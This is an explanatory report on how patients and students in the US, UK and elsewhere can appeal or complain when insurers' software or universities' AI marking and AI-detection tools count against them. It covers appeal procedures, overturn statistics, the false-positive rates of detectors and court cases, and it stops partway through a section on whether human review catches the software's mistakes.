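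A simple calculation supports Huq's concern with the system as a whole. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. If one in ten patients appeals and human reviewers correct 80% of the wrong refusals they see, appeals overturn 8 wrongful refusals. Improving the software to halve the wrongful refusals would prevent 50, including those of people too ill or too busy to appeal. But 50 patients would still be wrongly refused, and without an appeal they could do nothing about it. The 8 successful appeals might also show the developer what to fix, for example if several of those patients lived alone.

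A right to a well-calibrated decision would be hard for one person to use. A student told that she has a 20% chance of failing can't tell from her own result whether the figure was right. She would need data on many other students, which the university or the developer holds. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the software predicts the right thing. The healthcare software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but still passed over sicker Black patients.

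The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Kaminski and Urban defend a right to challenge a decision, which doesn't require a human to make the initial decision. Huq mainly argues against the stronger claim that a human should decide. A deployer could let accurate software make the first decision and still give everyone a real chance to dispute it.

How much that chance helps people depends largely on how precisely the law describes it. Article 22 lets people contest a decision but doesn't say who must hear the challenge, what standard they should apply, or what happens in the meantime. The US rules on disputed credit card bills are more specific. A customer has 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, it can't try to collect the disputed amount. Under a similar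 rule, the insurer would have had to keep paying for the woman's nursing home care until it answered her challenge.

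## What can a patient do when an algorithm counts against them?

Medicare has an appeal specifically for patients whose insurer is about to stop paying for a nursing home, which suits the woman with the broken hip better than Europe's data protection laws would. The insurer must give such patients at least two days' notice, as hers did. She then has until noon on day 16, the day before her cover ends, to request a review by an independent body under contract to Medicare. The insurer must send this body her records and a detailed explanation, and the body normally decides within a day of receiving them. The insurer keeps paying if she wins, but if she loses, she owes the nursing home for each day after day 17.

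She can therefore get an answer quickly, but only if she telephones within about a day of reading the letter.

### From a denial to a court

Most denials concern treatment that hasn't started, and patients have more time to challenge them. The insurer must explain the denial in writing and say how to appeal. Most patients can also request their claim file, which may contain case notes, internal messages and phone recordings. Insurers should supply it within 30 days, according to ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*. *Health Insurance Claim Denied?* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2023) reports that many insurers make information about this right hard to find. Some patients who used it learned that the insurer had made errors in their case or had put them in a cost-saving programme. If a patient suspects that software made the decision, the file is probably her best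 way to find out whether anyone read her records.

The appeal goes first to the insurer itself, and only then to somebody independent.

| Step | Medicare Advantage | Most private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Patient appeals to the insurer | Within 65 days | Within 180 days |
| Insurer answers, if treatment hasn't started | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
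| Independent review | Automatic if the insurer upholds its denial | Patient must ask, within four months |
| After that | An administrative judge, an appeals council, then federal court | Court |

A private insurer has to accept the independent reviewer's decision. But federal rules limit these reviews to denials based on medical necessity. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* cites a study in which such denials made up 5% of the total. Most of the others were for administrative problems, excluded treatments or reasons the insurer didn't specify.

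A patient can also complain to a regulator. State insurance departments oversee the plans that insurers sell to individuals, and some states help with reviews. Pennsylvania lets patients request an independent review through an online form, according to Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*. But most workers insured through their job are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself. The federal Labor Department oversees these plans, which are exempt from most state insurance law, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) from KFF, a US health policy research organisation. The department recently accused a claims-processing company of denying claims in bulk without considering each patient's case, and the settlement created a fund to compensate the patients.

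A patient who sues over an employer's plan can usually recover the unpaid benefit, but not damages for harm to her health while she waited. The courts can also be slow, as the lawsuit over nH Predict shows.

### Rules on insurers' use of AI

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers deciding whether care is medically necessary have not been allowed to use software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must also review any denial made on medical grounds. CMS's guidance on the rule includes an example very like the invented case. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end her cover because of the prediction alone. The woman could cite this, though the doctor's signature on her letter would make it hard to prove that the insurer relied only on the prediction. She would have a better argument in the stairs, because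 the reviewer has to decide whether she still needs care.

Rules against discrimination are harder for a patient to use. A 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". These include tools that analyse medical necessity, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains. Organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The deadline for complying was May 2025, when the American College of Radiology noted that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear. The duty is still in force, as a court struck out only the regulation's provisions on gender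 identity, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied passed over sicker Black patients because it predicted cost, and a search for tools that use race as an input would have missed it. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped using disparate impact in 2026 to identify discrimination under Title VI, the main law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) also ended a requirement that the committees overseeing insurers' approval policies publish a yearly health equity analysis.

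Nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. The law firm Holland & Knight says California's SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, requires a qualified health professional to review decisions about medical necessity, so that software does not make them alone. The law also requires insurers to check and revise their tools periodically to keep them accurate. According to KFF, Texas lets its regulator inspect an insurer's software at any time, and Utah requires insurers to tell patients that they use AI.

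Enforcing these laws is mostly up to regulators. A Californian who thinks her insurer has broken SB 1120 can complain to the state, but she still has to use the ordinary appeals process to get her treatment. Someone in an employer-funded plan probably can't rely on the state law.

### Few appeals, many reversals

Medicare Advantage has the best records of how patients use appeals. In 2024 its insurers decided 52.8 million requests for prior authorisation and partly or fully denied 4.1 million, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of those.

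Patients appeal about 115 of every 1,000 denials. The insurer changes 93 and upholds 22. Nobody appeals the other 885, so 907 stand after the insurer's review.

The figures for 2025 look worse for patients, but KFF compiled them differently from those for 2024. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private plans that manage Medicaid, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. For 2024, KFF used the numbers that all Medicare Advantage insurers submit to the government. For 2025, it used percentages for non-urgent requests that the largest insurers had posted on their websites, weighted by membership.

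The weighting alone can make a large difference. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one changes 900 of 1,000 appealed denials while the other changes 40 of 100. Together they change 85% of appealed denials, but the average of their two rates is 65%. The drop from 80.7% to 67% therefore doesn't show that appeals have become less successful.

The HHS inspector general, who audits the department's programmes, has published figures by type of care. They cover requests made in June 2024 to 19 insurers, which insure about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). The first three columns come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last is calculated from them.

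| Care after a hospital stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Changed, per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 130 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 133 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 171 |

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, handled half of the requests to enter nursing facilities and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers changed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The figures don't cover decisions to end a stay, and they don't show whether an algorithm influenced any of the decisions.

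Patients' chances on appeal also varied widely between insurers. Appeals over rehabilitation succeeded 14% of the time at one insurer and 86% at another, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Even when patients won, a denial delayed this kind of care by five to six days on average, a third of the stay forecast for the woman with the broken hip.

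### How many of the other denials were wrong?

The appeal figures don't show how many of the 885 denials that nobody appealed were wrong. Applying the 80.7% to them gives another 714, but that estimate is fair only if they resembled the appealed denials. If patients and doctors appeal mainly when they have a strong case, few of the 885 may have been wrong.

An auditor could find out by choosing 400 unappealed denials at random and giving the files to doctors who don't know what the insurer decided. The auditor would mix in some approved requests so that the doctors couldn't guess. With 400 denials, chance would put the result off by at most about 5 percentage points in 19 samples out of 20 (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.049). If the doctors found that 120 of the 400 requests (30%) met the coverage rules, the best estimate for the 885 would be 266 wrong denials, give or take about 40. A sample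 of 400 is enough whether there are ten thousand denials or four million, but comparing insurers would take about 400 from each.

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), investigators at the HHS Office of Inspector General took a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Experts on Medicare's rules checked the files, and physicians also checked those where the medical need was in question. The investigators estimated that 13% of the insurers' denials that week were for requests that met Medicare's rules.

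In that same year, insurers changed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. So the overturn rate on appeal can be high even when the rate of wrong denials is much lower. The 13% figure also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that the insurer had denied each request, they depended on the records the insurer sent, and the sample included appealed denials. The figure also predates the current rules on AI.

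Still, at a rate of 13%, 130 of every 1,000 requests denied in 2024 would have met the rules, or more than 500,000 in all. Appeals changed only 93 per 1,000, and some of those denials may have been correct when the insurer made them.

### Why insurers change so many decisions

Insurers mostly blame paperwork. In Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, their trade association, AHIP, objects that the inspector general ignored the context of denials, including missing documents. If a doctor forgets to send a test result and includes it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to deny the request and to approve it later. But in some of the 2019 cases, the insurer had asked for documents it didn't need or already had. One insurer denied a patient Botox for incontinence for lack of information about earlier treatment, although the doctor had sent those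 records with the request.

Connole reports that Miranda Yaver, who studies insurance denials, proposes requiring insurers to give a reason whenever they reverse a denial. This would help to separate reversals due to the insurer's mistakes from those due to late paperwork or changes in the patient's condition.

Insurers may also reverse denials to protect their ratings. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the denial, that counts against the insurer's star rating, Medicare's public quality score, which also affects how much the government pays the insurer. As KFF points out, an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede them. It would then reverse some denials that it still considered right.

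The inspector general has suggested another possible explanation, that the prospect of independent review makes insurers check their denials more carefully on appeal. Either explanation could account for the lower overturn rates in Medicaid and marketplace plans, where independent review is not automatic. If either is right, independent review also helps patients whose cases never reach it.

The ratings will soon put less pressure on insurers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, CMS is removing several measures from the 2029 ratings, which will use data from 2027. These include how the independent reviewer decides appeals, how many members complain about a plan (Hirschman's "voice") and how many choose to leave it (his "exit"). CMS says it is removing measures that concern administrative processes or that hardly differ between plans. If insurers start to uphold many more denials in 2027,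 that will suggest the ratings had led to some of the reversals.

### Why patients don't appeal

In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, 21% of 4,589 privately insured adults said that an insurer had denied care a doctor recommended to them or a family member in the past year. About half of them had appealed. This figure can't be compared with the much lower appeal rate of 11.5% in Medicare Advantage, because people are more likely to remember a serious denial, and some may have counted a complaint by phone as an appeal.

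Some of those who didn't appeal doubted that they had the right or didn't know whom to contact. Many others thought it would make no difference, and they had some reason to be pessimistic. Among people who challenged a denial of treatment they had not yet received, 30% got it approved, a quarter got something else approved, and a third received another denial. Nearly 80% of those who received an answer waited at least two weeks.

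People who have already had the treatment face pressure to pay for it while they wait for the insurer. Some members of the survey's focus groups said their hospital or doctor had threatened to send the bill to debt collectors during that wait. One man, Oscar, paid for his lab tests because he was afraid the dispute might damage his credit record.

These reasons have little to do with whether the insurer was right, so some of the denials that patients don't appeal are probably wrong. The reasons also suggest that more patients would appeal if it were easier.

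### Appeals written with AI

AI has made it much easier to write an appeal letter. Tools, some of them free, now combine a patient's records, the insurer's policy and clinical guidelines into an appeal. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents them as a way for patients to fight back against insurers' own AI. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that insists on an X-ray before an MRI scan. If a California regulator has overturned a denial like that, the AI can reuse the regulator's argument from a decision few patients would have found themselves.

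Suppose such tools doubled the share of denials that patients appeal, from 11.5% to 23%, and half of the extra appeals succeeded. Insurers would then change about 150 of every 1,000 denials instead of 93. Both assumptions are guesses, and there is little independent evidence on whether letters written with AI succeed more often. A patients' charity could test this by offering the tool to a random half of the people who ask it for help and comparing how many in each half get their treatment.

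A well-written appeal letter can't make up for a missing test result, and AI sometimes invents the studies it cites, so the patient's doctor should read an AI-written letter before the patient sends it. Insurers can also use AI to process the extra appeals, so more letters might not bring more human attention. And the patient may give up some privacy, because the main US medical privacy law doesn't apply to technology companies that are neither insurers nor healthcare providers, as KFF notes.

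### When medical AI makes a mistake

A patient whose insurer denies treatment gets a letter saying so, but a patient whose cancer is missed because software marked the X-ray as normal may never learn that software was involved.

In the United States, whether anyone has to tell a patient about the use of AI in their care depends mainly on the state. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Congress has passed no significant law on AI in healthcare, but many states have. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when AI is used in their treatment. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read them first. England has no similar law for medical AI, although data protection law requires hospitals to explain in general terms how they use patients' data.

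An NHS patient in England can complain to the hospital, or to the NHS body that pays for the care, normally within 12 months of finding out about the problem. The hospital should acknowledge the complaint within three working days, then investigate and reply. A patient who isn't satisfied can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which is independent and free to use. The ombudsman can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in how the hospital works. It can't force the hospital to comply, but hospitals nearly always do.

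The ombudsman looks at the care the hospital provided, so the patient doesn't have to prove whether the radiologist or the software made the mistake. The software's output could still be important evidence. LungIMPACT patients whose cancer was flagged by the software but not by the radiologist would have had good reason to ask questions, but only if they knew what the software had found. A patient in the UK can get a free copy of their records, normally within a month, and should ask specifically for any AI result.

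American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have a complaints procedure too. Medicare patients can also complain about the quality of their care to the same kind of independent body that reviews decisions to end nursing home cover. Other patients can complain to a state regulator or sue for malpractice, though suing is expensive and usually requires an expert witness.

### Reports to the regulators

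Patients can also report a faulty medical device, including software, to the regulator. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through its MedWatch programme, and in the UK it is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), through the Yellow Card scheme. Both regulators look for patterns across many reports, and can warn hospitals or have a product corrected or withdrawn. They will not settle the patient's own complaint. Reporting is voluntary for patients, but manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused.

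The FDA receives more than two million reports about medical devices each year, but few concern AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about the 823 AI devices it studied, and even those may have had nothing to do with the AI. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI and judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information for them to tell.

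It isn't clear how many of these reports came from patients, but probably few did, because manufacturers file the great majority of device reports. The MHRA does not appear to publish a comparable count for AI.

The low numbers are weak evidence that AI devices seldom do harm. A patient can tell when an insulin pump stops working, but if software misses a small tumour, she finds out a year later that she has cancer and has no reason to suspect the software. Much of the software that affects patients also falls outside these schemes. An insurer's forecasting program is not a medical device, and US law exempts some software that only advises clinicians.

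Hospitals are much better placed than patients to find such mistakes, because they hold both the software's results and the later diagnoses. Whenever a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer, the hospital could check the software's results for their earlier X-rays, tell the patient if the software had missed the cancer, and report the case itself.

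## What can a student do when an algorithm counts against them?

A student always sees her mark, so she has something to challenge even if nobody tells her that software helped to set it. Universities also use software to detect essays written by AI, and a high score can lead to a charge of cheating. The university then has to prove that she cheated, whereas a student who challenges a mark is asking it to reconsider.

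### School exams in England

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. Its regulations require human judgement in marking, and Ofqual (2024) added that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair. Boards may use AI to support or check human markers. They may also let a computer apply a fixed marking key written by experts, which Ofqual doesn't count as AI. In January 2026 Ofqual confirmed that the rule still applied. Ofqual has reason to be careful because of the algorithm it used to set grades in 2020.

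A student who thinks a GCSE or A-level mark is wrong normally asks her school to request a review of marking from the exam board. The school can get a copy of the marked paper first. Another examiner then checks whether the first one applied the mark scheme properly, and changes the mark only to correct an error. If an essay got 18 out of 30 and the reviewer would have given it 20, the 18 stands if a reasonable examiner could have given it. A review can also lower the mark. The board charges a fee, which it normally refunds if the grade changes. If the school is still dissatisfied, it can appeal to the board and then ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed the rules.

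The review ensures that a person looks at the paper again, even if software helped with the first mark. But the reviewer examines the mark, not how the board arrived at it. A student who suspected that a board was using AI alone to mark papers would have to raise this with the board or Ofqual.

### Appealing a university mark

Ofqual's rule doesn't apply to degrees, and UK universities decide for themselves how to mark. A student starts with the university's own appeal procedure. If that fails, a student in England or Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), which says its service is free and can be used without a lawyer. The student normally has 12 months from the university's final decision to complain, though in May the OIA (2026) began consulting on changes, including to the time limit. The OIA can recommend that a university reconsider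 a case or pay compensation, and universities nearly always comply.

The OIA cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement, meaning a judgement for which an academic expert's opinion is essential. The student whose dissertation got 58 when she needed 60 therefore can't ask the OIA to decide that it deserved 60. She can complain that the university skipped a second marking its rules required, or that the examiner was biased.

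AI marking may weaken the rule that students can't dispute academic judgement. Jim Dickinson, an editor at the higher education website Wonkhe, argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that the law protects a mark because an expert looked at the work and formed a view. He says a student can still dispute whether anyone formed that view, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. The OIA's draft of its new rules seems to support this argument, since it describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the right expertise can make.

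Universities usually answer that a lecturer checks the AI's mark and signs it off. Dickinson doubts that this is enough, and Ofqual has warned that people may check a machine's mark uncritically. A university could also reply that its experts wrote the marking criteria and tested the software, so the mark still rests on their judgement. That reply is weaker when the complaint is about one dissertation that none of them read. The student's argument is untested, and even if she won, the OIA would at most recommend that an academic mark the dissertation properly. The academic might also give it 58 rather than 60.

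It is easier for a student to argue that software decided a mark than to prove it. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises a case in which an MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and said a detection tool showed that AI had written part of the feedback. The university denied using AI. It said that markers followed a template, that detection tools were not conclusive, and that the supposedly AI-written passages sounded no different from the rest.

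The OIA rejected the complaint. It thought the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account of their marking than to the tool. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The OIA could not consider the complaint about the feedback's quality because it challenged academic judgement. A student can request records from the marking system, and these would have made a stronger case if, for example, they showed that the marker had opened the dissertation for only two minutes.

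How much a student needs to prove depends on her university's rules, which differ even within one country. According to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, the University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review its output and remain responsible for the judgement. The University of Sydney prohibits AI-generated marks in assessments that count towards a result, but permits approved AI tools for feedback and practice work. A student at Sydney would therefore only have to show that AI had produced her mark, while a student at Melbourne would have to show that the lecturer hadn't really reviewed the AI's output.

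Such rules can also go out of date when an update changes what a tool does. In the article, the doctoral researcher Biranchi Poudyal imagines a university that approves a tool for drafting feedback. After an update, the tool also proposes grades, and the lecturer clicks "Confirm". Poudyal argues that the university should have to approve the tool again, because it now influences a judgement about what the student has achieved.

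### What a detector's score is worth

A plagiarism checker compares an essay with published texts and earlier students' papers, so it can show the panel what a student copied. AI-written text usually has no original, so detectors look for patterns instead, such as uniform sentences, according to *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026), guidance from the American law firm Steptoe. Do explains in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (2026) that many detectors measure how predictable the wording is. These detectors are more likely to flag plain, repetitive phrasing as machine-written than varied, surprising phrasing.

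AI-detection scores are easy to misread. Turnitin, a widely used detector, estimates what percentage of a text AI wrote. A score of 100% means that the software attributes the whole essay to AI, not that the attribution is certain to be correct.

Even a fairly accurate detector flags many innocent students, because most students write their own essays. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the other 900. It would flag 80 AI-written essays and 18 student-written ones, so about 18% of the flagged students (18 of 98) would be innocent. If students learned to disguise AI text and the detector caught only 40% of it, that share would rise to 31% (18 of 58).

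The false accusations may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 100 of the students learned English as a second language, and AI use is as common among them as among the other students. The detector wrongly flags 11% of their honest essays and 1% of the other students' honest essays.

| Students | Essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
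| First-language English | 900 | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| Second-language English | 100 | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 18 | 18% |

The overall false alarm rate is still 2%, so a university that knew only this figure would not notice the difference. UK universities generally decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether the student more likely than not broke the rules. By that standard, a score alone would be enough to find the average flagged student in the example guilty, and a panel that relied on it would punish 18 innocent students. For the second-language students, the score would not make guilt more likely than innocence.

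The best-known evidence of such a difference dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tried seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors classified 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. Do's explanation is that people writing carefully in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and sentence patterns, which makes their writing more predictable. Both detectors and chatbots have changed since the study, and Poudyal warns that the result doesn't show how accurate current products are.

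Later tests have had mixed results. Do, who runs an education technology company, cites a study of 160 genuine student assignments that found no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a detector that wrongly flags nearly 2% of genuine work would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 160. Steptoe cites a 2025 study by Michaela Murdock and Aditya Tadinada, which concluded that detectors can't reliably recognise scientific text that AI has rewritten. Results vary so much between detectors and between groups of students that a university can't rely on figures from someone else's test.

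When Turnitin launched its AI-writing detector, it estimated the tool's false alarm rate at about 1%. Vanderbilt University calculated that, at that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had checked in a year, and switched it off.

### Accused students and the adjudicator

The OIA, which adjudicates student complaints, puts the burden of proof on the university in its *Casework note* on complaints about AI. The university should tell the student in writing what she may have done wrong and why it thinks so, and share all its evidence, including any detector report. She should get a chance to explain how she prepared the work and to supply notes and drafts. The university should also consider whether a disability or writing in a second language could explain what made it suspicious.

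Students have won complaints against universities that handled such cases unfairly. An autistic student received a mark of zero for an essay that an AI detector had flagged. The student sent in plans and notes, and pointed out that the detector had flagged an earlier essay which the university had then accepted as genuine. The university rejected the appeal. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator found that the panel had not properly considered this evidence, had compared the essay with other work without showing the student everything it relied on, and had not given enough reasons. When the university reconsidered the case, it decided there had been no misconduct.

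In another case, a university called an international student to a viva (oral examination) after Turnitin flagged some coursework. The university judged that the student didn't understand the work well enough and gave the coursework zero. The student said that a lot of time had passed. They admitted to using Grammarly, a writing assistant, but believed the rules allowed it. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university shared none of its evidence before the viva and never asked how the student had worked on the assignment.

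Drafts can help even when an essay contains false references, which are often a sign of AI. A postgraduate student accused on those grounds produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university failed the student anyway, and its decision didn't explain why it found this evidence unconvincing. After the OIA raised this, the university offered to consider the case afresh.

The OIA has published summaries of five complaints from accused students. It upheld two fully and one partly, rejected one and helped to settle one. It chose these cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often students win. According to the OIA, the student whose complaint it rejected had told examiners in a viva that AI had helped with a dissertation, but had not declared this on the submission form. In most of the five cases, the student got a new decision from the same university, which could reach the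 same result.

### Students in court

Courts also look mainly at how a university reached its decision. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the New York judge Marber (2026) ruled on the case of Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University. In November 2024 Newby handed in a history essay written with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor gave it zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and sent results from two other detectors, which both classed the essay as human-written.

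The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a workshop on plagiarism. The professor, surprised, emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, and suggested that Newby object again. Newby appealed the next day. Two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

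Newby's penalty was only a workshop, but his parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Newby sued in July 2025. On 28 January 2026, 14 months after the accusation, Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from his record. She did not grant his request for tuition and costs.

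Marber held that the university had ignored Newby's evidence, denied him an adviser and made the appeal meaningless by letting one person decide both stages. She also thought the professor's email undermined the accusation, although it reads more like surprise at the procedure than a change of mind about the essay. She found that the university had no sound basis for its decision, which is a narrower finding than the one CBS News reported, that Newby did not use AI. She did not rule that universities can't use detectors, and she criticised Adelphi for disregarding the two that favoured Newby.

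The University of Minnesota won a similar case without relying on a detector. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) describes how four faculty members suspected Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, of using AI on an exam in August 2024. One of them put the questions to an AI program and found its answers similar to Yang's. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page reply and chose a formal hearing, where he had an advocate and both sides could question witnesses.

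The panel unanimously decided that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. It pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in his testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work. Yang brought several lawsuits, and a federal court dismissed one in October 2025. On 2 February 2026, about 18 months after the exam, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. It noted that Yang had known of the charges for months and had received a full hearing, and found enough evidence to support the panel's conclusion.

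Yang's hearing was much fairer than Newby's, but some of the evidence had the same weakness as a detector score. Graders who say they can recognise AI writing also sometimes mistake human writing for it, and nobody had measured how often these graders did. The irrelevant sources and inconsistent answers were better evidence because Yang could examine and dispute them.

Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports on a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose thesis had false entries in its reference list. The student said the errors appeared when he asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and he produced an earlier version without them. The university still found fraud, because three references in the text were missing from the list and it assumed they were invented too. A Dutch judge looked for the three sources online, found a relevant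 match for each, with the right author and year, and cleared the student.

That summer the same court, the Council of State, ruled against two other students accused of fraud involving AI. The court requires solid evidence of fraud, and a student at the Open Universiteit argued from its earlier rulings that a university must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. A detector that was wrong about 18 of every 98 students it flagged would fall far short of that standard.

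Other students had mixed results in 2026. A student in Houston successfully appealed an F within the university (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). A Dubai court upheld a master's student's dismissal over a thesis with fabricated references (Ali, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*). A French university excluded a student for three months because AI might have written parts of a group assignment, and she asked a court to intervene urgently, without much success (Boero, 2026, *Accusée d'avoir utilisé l'IA, une étudiante de la Sorbonne risque gros*). An ordinary lawsuit would be little use against such a short exclusion, since Newby's took six months from filing to judgment.

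### The universities' case

The OIA says universities have a responsibility to investigate concerns about academic standards. Students who write their own essays lose out if others get better marks for a chatbot's work. According to Do, a 2026 survey found that 12% of UK undergraduates had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. Such text has no original to compare it with, so a university that waited for certainty would rarely catch a student who didn't admit to using AI.

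A detector can therefore be a reasonable way to decide whom to question. Suppose the university in the earlier example gives all 98 flagged students a viva, which 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent fail. Of the 66 who fail, 64 used AI and about 2 did not, so about 3% of those who fail are innocent, compared with 18% of those flagged. At half an hour each, the vivas would take 49 hours, which is not much for 1,000 essays.

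The viva works this well only if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. A student who writes plainly because English is her second language may also struggle to defend her essay aloud, especially months later. If 30% of innocent second-language students failed the viva, about a third of those in this group who failed would be innocent. Asking for drafts would help, because a student's fluency doesn't affect whether she kept them.

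The University of Glasgow lists other warning signs for its staff, such as real references that don't support the claim, or unexpected Americanisms in British English. It tells staff that these signs don't prove a student used AI, and that staff may hold an exploratory interview or ask for drafts before making a formal referral. *Catching the wrong students*, published by the higher education think tank HEPI, calls on universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until someone independent has validated them.

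Many universities also treat a first or minor offence as a chance to teach the student the rules, which the OIA considers good practice. A mistaken finding then does less harm, but it may also be less likely that anyone discovers the mistake. A student who only has to attend a workshop has little reason to spend months on a complaint, and the finding may still count against her if a detector flags her again.

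No one can say how often universities accuse the wrong student. The OIA receives few complaints about AI, although universities tell it that their own cases are increasing. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 cases for 2024/25, of which the university found 12 proven and 2 not proven. One of the 12 students got an informal reprimand, ten lost marks and one was expelled. The figures don't show whether those decisions were right. Some universities can't supply even these figures. According to its *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct*, the University of East Anglia had 453 formal investigations of suspected plagiarism and collusion in 2023–24, and would have to open every file, at ten minutes each, to find out which ones involved AI.

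Universities could avoid many of these disputes by changing what they ask students to do. Steptoe suggests holding supervised or oral exams, or requiring several drafts. With supervised exams there would be much less need for detectors, but a two-hour exam can't test whether a student can research a question for three weeks and write up what she found.

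## Does human review correct the machine's mistakes?

Universities say a lecturer signs off the software's mark, and insurers say a physician makes every denial. Much of the law on automated decisions also treats a human decision as the safeguard. How well human review protects students and patients depends on how often the reviewer catches and corrects the software's mistakes.

### Three designs

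In one form of human review, the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and decides whether to accept it. In another, the reviewer and the AI judge the case separately, and somebody compares their answers. An organisation can also act on the AI's answer and have a person review it only after a complaint.

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer before judging the case may make two related errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, whether it came from a machine or a person. For example, a lecturer who would have given an essay 66 might give it 61 after seeing the software's mark of 58.

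Suppose software marks 1,000 essays and gets 100 of them wrong, 50 too low and 50 too high. A lecturer needs 20 minutes to mark an essay properly, so marking all 1,000 without software would take about 333 hours.

| Design | Staff time | Wrong AI marks found |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer sees the software's mark first | 83 hours | 30 |
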